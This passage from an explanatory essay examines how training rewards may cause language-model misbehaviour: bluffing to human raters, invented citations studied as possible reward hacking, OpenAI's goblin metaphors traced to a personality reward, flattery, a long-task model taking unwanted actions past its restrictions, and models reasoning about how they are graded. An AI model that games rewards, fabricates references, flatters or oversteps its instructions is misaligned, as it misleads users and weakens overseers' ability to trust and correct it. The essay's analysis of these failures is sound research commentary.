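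However, expected reward is a poor guide to how far a model will change. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the full reward for admitting uncertainty, so a model could have earned the maximum by never answering. The trained model still answered nearly 45 per cent of the questions in one test, perhaps because leaving its confident answers alone was the smallest change that would raise its reward. *KARL* (2026) describes how training could instead get stuck with a model that always abstained. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake, and early in training there were often only wrong answers and abstentions to compare. To predict either result, we would need to know how the model behaved at the start and how strongly training held it to that behaviour.

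Researchers have since trained models to follow a stated confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that this largely preserves a model's other abilities, so scoring can discourage guessing without making the model much less useful in general.

Released chatbots may also have learned to bluff from human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices could encourage bluffing even if every public test gave credit for "I don't know".

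*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) investigated whether rewards explain why models invent references. Naboulsi published predictions in advance, then compared twelve openly available models from different stages of training on 900 questions. Models invented references at a rate of 56.7 per cent after the later stages of training, compared with 4.8 per cent before. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in models that had been through those stages. However, the later training did not have the most effect where inventing a reference was most tempting, as Naboulsi had predicted it would. The models might also have been following instructions, since someone who asks for citations seems to want some. Naboulsi concluded "possibly, but not proven", and said that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

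### The goblins

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. ChatGPT kept mentioning the creatures in metaphors, and did so even more often with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose.

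Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblins. Compared with other responses, a Nerdy one therefore contained on average

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

times as many. This alone doesn't incriminate the reward, because the Nerdy instructions asked for playful language and might have produced goblins without any special training. So OpenAI compared answers to the same problems from the model's training. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

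This evidence is stronger than anything OpenAI reported about flattery, because it concerns what the suspected reward favoured. It doesn't show whether there was selection for goblins or only selection of them, since answers with goblins may have scored well because they were playful in other ways too. OpenAI could check this without training anything by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again.

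The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with or without them. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for further training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

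OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. The withdrawal removed the personality's instructions but left the effects of training in place. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, used creature words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it gave no figures for a model trained after these changes. Even if such a model stops using creature words, we won't know which of the two changes was responsible.

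Probably no one could have predicted goblins in particular. OpenAI could have run the same comparison before training, but it would have needed a reason to look for that word. Checking 50,000 words with a 5% false-positive rate would have produced about 2,500 false alarms. After users complained, OpenAI had only a few words to check.

### Unwanted actions on long tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long tasks had taken unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

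OpenAI attributed the misbehaviour partly to models getting worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model kept to its instructions for longer. OpenAI had not reported changing the training and rechecking the behaviour in the case of flattery. But a remedy can work without revealing the cause. A model might push past a restriction because it has lost track of it, or because training rewarded finishing the task, and frequent reminders could help in both cases.

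In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that releasing models gradually can help developers find an underlying problem, but thought it dangerous if they only patch each new symptom. We could check whether a repair fixed the underlying problem by testing the repaired model on kinds of failure that the developer had not used to design the repair.

OpenAI has reported that o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about how their work would be graded over parts of their reinforcement learning. This links the habit to a period of training but not to a particular reward. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* attributes what appears to be the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face to training that rewarded high scores, but this is a commentator's interpretation, not an investigator's finding.

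### Testing a developer's diagnosis

Researchers have tested only one of these explanations, the one about scoring, by changing only the suspected signal and measuring the behaviour again. They used small models and worked outside the company whose staff had proposed the explanation. OpenAI's training records provide good evidence for its explanation of the goblins, but its explanation of the flattery relies much more on plausibility.

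Testing the flattery account properly would take more than removing the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI suspected that several changes had caused the problem only in combination. If flattery needed both the new signal and the fresher data, removing either would cure it, and each experiment on its own would seem to have found *the* cause. With three changes, OpenAI would have to train

$$2^3 = 8$$

versions to try every combination. It might need to repeat only the last stage of training for this, but that is still a lot of work to explain an update it had already withdrawn.

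OpenAI also has an interest in which explanations people accept. The goblins were harmless and funny, and OpenAI published its account of them after days of public speculation, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. The scoring explanation puts much of the blame on tests the whole industry uses, although each developer decides what its own training rewards. But OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it released the flattering update despite its testers' doubts, so that part of its account is easier to believe.

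Wei and colleagues published their code and used models that anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat their experiment. But only OpenAI has the records needed to check how many of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from the Nerdy personality.
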